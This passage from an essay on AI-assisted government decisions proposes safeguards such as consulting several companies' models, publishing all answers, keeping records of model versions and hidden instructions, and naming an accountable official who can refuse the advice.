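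Consulting several companies' models reduces the power of any one company. If three models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. That gain disappears if they all make the same mistakes, and different models often give similar answers. Using several models also gives a leader more chances to find one that agrees with him, just as Park's client could visit three diviners. To prevent this, the rule would have to require him to publish all the answers.

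Records would make these rules enforceable. They should include the exact question, every attempt, the model version and, if the company will provide them, the model's hidden instructions. Without the version, nobody could repeat the consultation once the company replaced the model. Publishing the instructions could also weaken attempts at persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues in which labeling a chatbot as persuasive had little effect on its own. People changed their views less when they saw the label and also read the chatbot's exact instructions.

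The records should also note how things turned out, because the students in Jones and colleagues' study learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they saw the results. General warnings are a poor substitute. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a finding that the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how people took diagnostic advice. Making an answer easier to check had more reliable effects. In the example of the leader who wanted the truth, a check that cost 12 would not have been worth making, but one that cost 1 would. A model could reduce the cost of checking that much by giving the page and paragraph for each claim.

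Finally, a government could name a person who has to answer for the decision. The Kenyan and Nigerian workers' accounts suggest that such a person would check the AI's advice more. But in the model of the cautious official, if critics blame him more for rejecting the advice than for following it, he will follow it even when he thinks it is wrong. An inquiry should therefore ask the named person for his reasons whether he followed the advice or rejected it.

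The named person would also need the authority to say no. Otherwise a leader could appoint him just to have someone to punish, as Emperor Cheng punished his chancellor. For a decision as serious as going to war, the named person should probably be the leader. A president who had to sign a statement of his own reasons before the order went out would find it much harder to say later that the model had decided.
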